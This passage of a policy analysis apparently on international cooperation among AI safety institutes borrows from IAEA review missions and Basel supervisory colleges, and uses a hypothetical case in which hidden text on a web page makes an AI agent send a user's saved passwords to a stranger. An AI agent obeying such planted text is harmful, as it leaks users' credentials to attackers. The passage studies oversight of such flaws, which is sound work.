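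Most AI institutes have no rules that reviewers could compare with a standard, so they would do better to copy the IAEA's missions. Reviewers could choose a finished evaluation of an open-weight model, read the plan and logs, check them against the Network's July 2026 guidance and rerun part of the test. Reviewing tests of unreleased models would be more useful, but reviewers would usually need the developer's consent, which they would not need for an open-weight model.

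The reviewers could also examine whether politicians can change an institute's findings, as critics fear they could at the American centre. But the 2007 mission to Japan was too generous on this kind of question, and officials may be even more reluctant to criticise a partner whose companies supply the models they want to test.

### Colleges of supervisors

A supervisory college is a standing group of the authorities that oversee one international bank. The home country's supervisor runs it, and supervisors from host countries take part.

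A hypothetical Canadian bank has a large subsidiary in the United States, a big branch in London and a small office in Singapore. The Canadian supervisor might invite its American and British counterparts to a small "core" college and include Singapore's supervisor in a wider "universal" one. The core members could see detailed risk assessments and the bank's plans for raising capital. The Singaporean supervisor would get a more general account of the bank's risks and of what the others plan to examine. Members usually sign confidentiality agreements before exchanging this information.

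Suppose British examiners find that a Canadian bank's London branch uses a faulty model to estimate its trading losses. They tell the Canadian supervisor, which checks whether the bank uses the same model elsewhere and warns the Americans. The bank's supervisory college can divide the work of examining the model, but each supervisor decides what to do under its own law. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026) explains that colleges are generally not meant to make decisions. It recommends that core colleges for the largest banks meet at least once a year, in person or partly in person, and that home supervisors keep emergency contact lists. It also warns that members may share less information if a college is too large.

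Supervisory colleges have been difficult to run. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) states that in 2015 the main problems were sharing information, assessing risks together and preparing for crises. Supervisors had made progress by 2017.

A college can also fail because nobody is responsible for the whole firm. In the late 1980s, supervisors from several countries formed a college for BCCI, whose main companies were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but whose managers worked largely from London. No supervisor had a full view of the group, and the college did not uncover the extent of the fraud before the bank collapsed. The *Proposed Criteria for Assessing the Home Supervisor's Capabilities*, written for the Basel minimum standards, therefore include the legal power to supervise a bank worldwide, collect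 information from it and exchange that information with host supervisors.

#### A college for one AI developer

A supervisory college for OpenAI or Anthropic would have the same problem as the BCCI college. The US government is the natural home supervisor, but CAISI can't demand information from either company, and the government might not want to share what it has. The EU AI Office could demand information, but it would depend on documents from a company based mainly outside Europe.

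The members would also need permission to share. Until they have legal gateways, a developer could sign one agreement that names the members and lists what each may see. This would be quicker than asking for consent each time, but the developer could still leave out anything embarrassing or end the agreement.

Host institutes would also need something to contribute. According to the Basel Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026), host supervisors know the local market and can deal directly with a bank's local business. An AI developer may sell to a country over the internet without an office there, so the local institute may have nobody to question. The institute could still report misuse, test the model in local languages and find out which hospitals or banks depend on it.

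Mistral would be a sensible company for a first trial. It is based in France, so the AI Office, which already has the power to demand information, could act as home supervisor. Mistral also signed the Paris Call. If Mistral agreed, the AI Office could start with the British and French institutes and invite others later. Because Mistral's models trail the best American ones, the college would learn less about the most dangerous abilities, but governments might be more willing to share what they found.

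### A weakness in a model sold everywhere

Suppose AISI discovers that hidden text on a web page can make an American company's AI agent send a user's saved passwords to a stranger. The company sells the model in all ten members' markets. AISI found the weakness while using special access the company provided, and their agreement requires consent before AISI shares confidential details with other institutes.

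#### Under today's arrangements

| Who could learn of it | From whom | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | AISI | Repair the agent, perhaps within a day |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | AISI, if the agreement allows it | Warn British organisations |
| United States | The developer, or Britain through Five Eyes if the agreement allows it | Warn American organisations and press for a repair |
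| Australia and Canada | The developer, or Britain through Five Eyes if the agreement allows it | Warn their own organisations |
| EU AI Office | The developer, or AISI with consent | Demand documents, evaluate the model and, if it finds a serious systemic risk, request a repair on pain of a fine |
| France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea | The developer, or AISI with consent | Issue warnings; South Korea's science ministry could also investigate if it suspected a breach of its AI law |

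If the developer quickly repairs the model on its own servers, users in Nairobi will be as safe as users in London, even if no Kenyan official hears of the problem.

The arrangements are much weaker if the developer delays, perhaps because the repair would make the agent less useful. AISI can't order the developer to act. AISI could publish a general warning, but might then lose access to the company's next model. The AI Office has stronger powers but may not know that it should use them. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but a weakness that nobody has exploited probably doesn't count as one.

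If AISI had found the weakness through an ordinary customer account, it could tell the other members the same day, provided it trusted them to keep the details from attackers. Institutes therefore have a good reason to keep testing models through ordinary accounts after release, even when they had special access beforehand.

#### With powers and a gateway

If Parliament gave AISI the power to demand access to models and order repairs, along with a legal gateway for sharing what it learns, Britain and the EU would both have statutory powers. AISI would also have a strong claim to be a "regulatory authority" that may receive confidential information under the EU AI Act.

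AISI could send its full report to the AI Office on the same day it tells the developer. The AI Office would still need its own evaluation, but its experts would know which web page to load and which settings to use, so they might confirm the problem in days instead of searching for weeks.

AISI could then order a repair by a fixed date, and the AI Office could request one under its own law. A developer with annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for ignoring the European request. The company would probably repair the model everywhere, since maintaining a version with a known flaw for other countries would be expensive and embarrassing. The powers of two members could therefore protect users in all ten.

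The other members would benefit from the repair but would not automatically see the confidential report. A South Korean official who wanted to check whether the repair worked in Korean would still need the developer's consent or a separate gateway. The company might also temporarily withdraw the agent from Britain and the EU and leave it unrepaired elsewhere. If the model were open-weight, neither authority could repair the copies people had already downloaded.

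A stronger statute could also cover the next version. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "release gate", where regulators could require further tests or safeguards before allowing a potentially dangerous model onto the market. Once AISI had found the password problem, regulators could require the developer to show that the next model did not have the same weakness. Even with a gate, regulators might have missed the problem the first time if nobody had thought to test for it.
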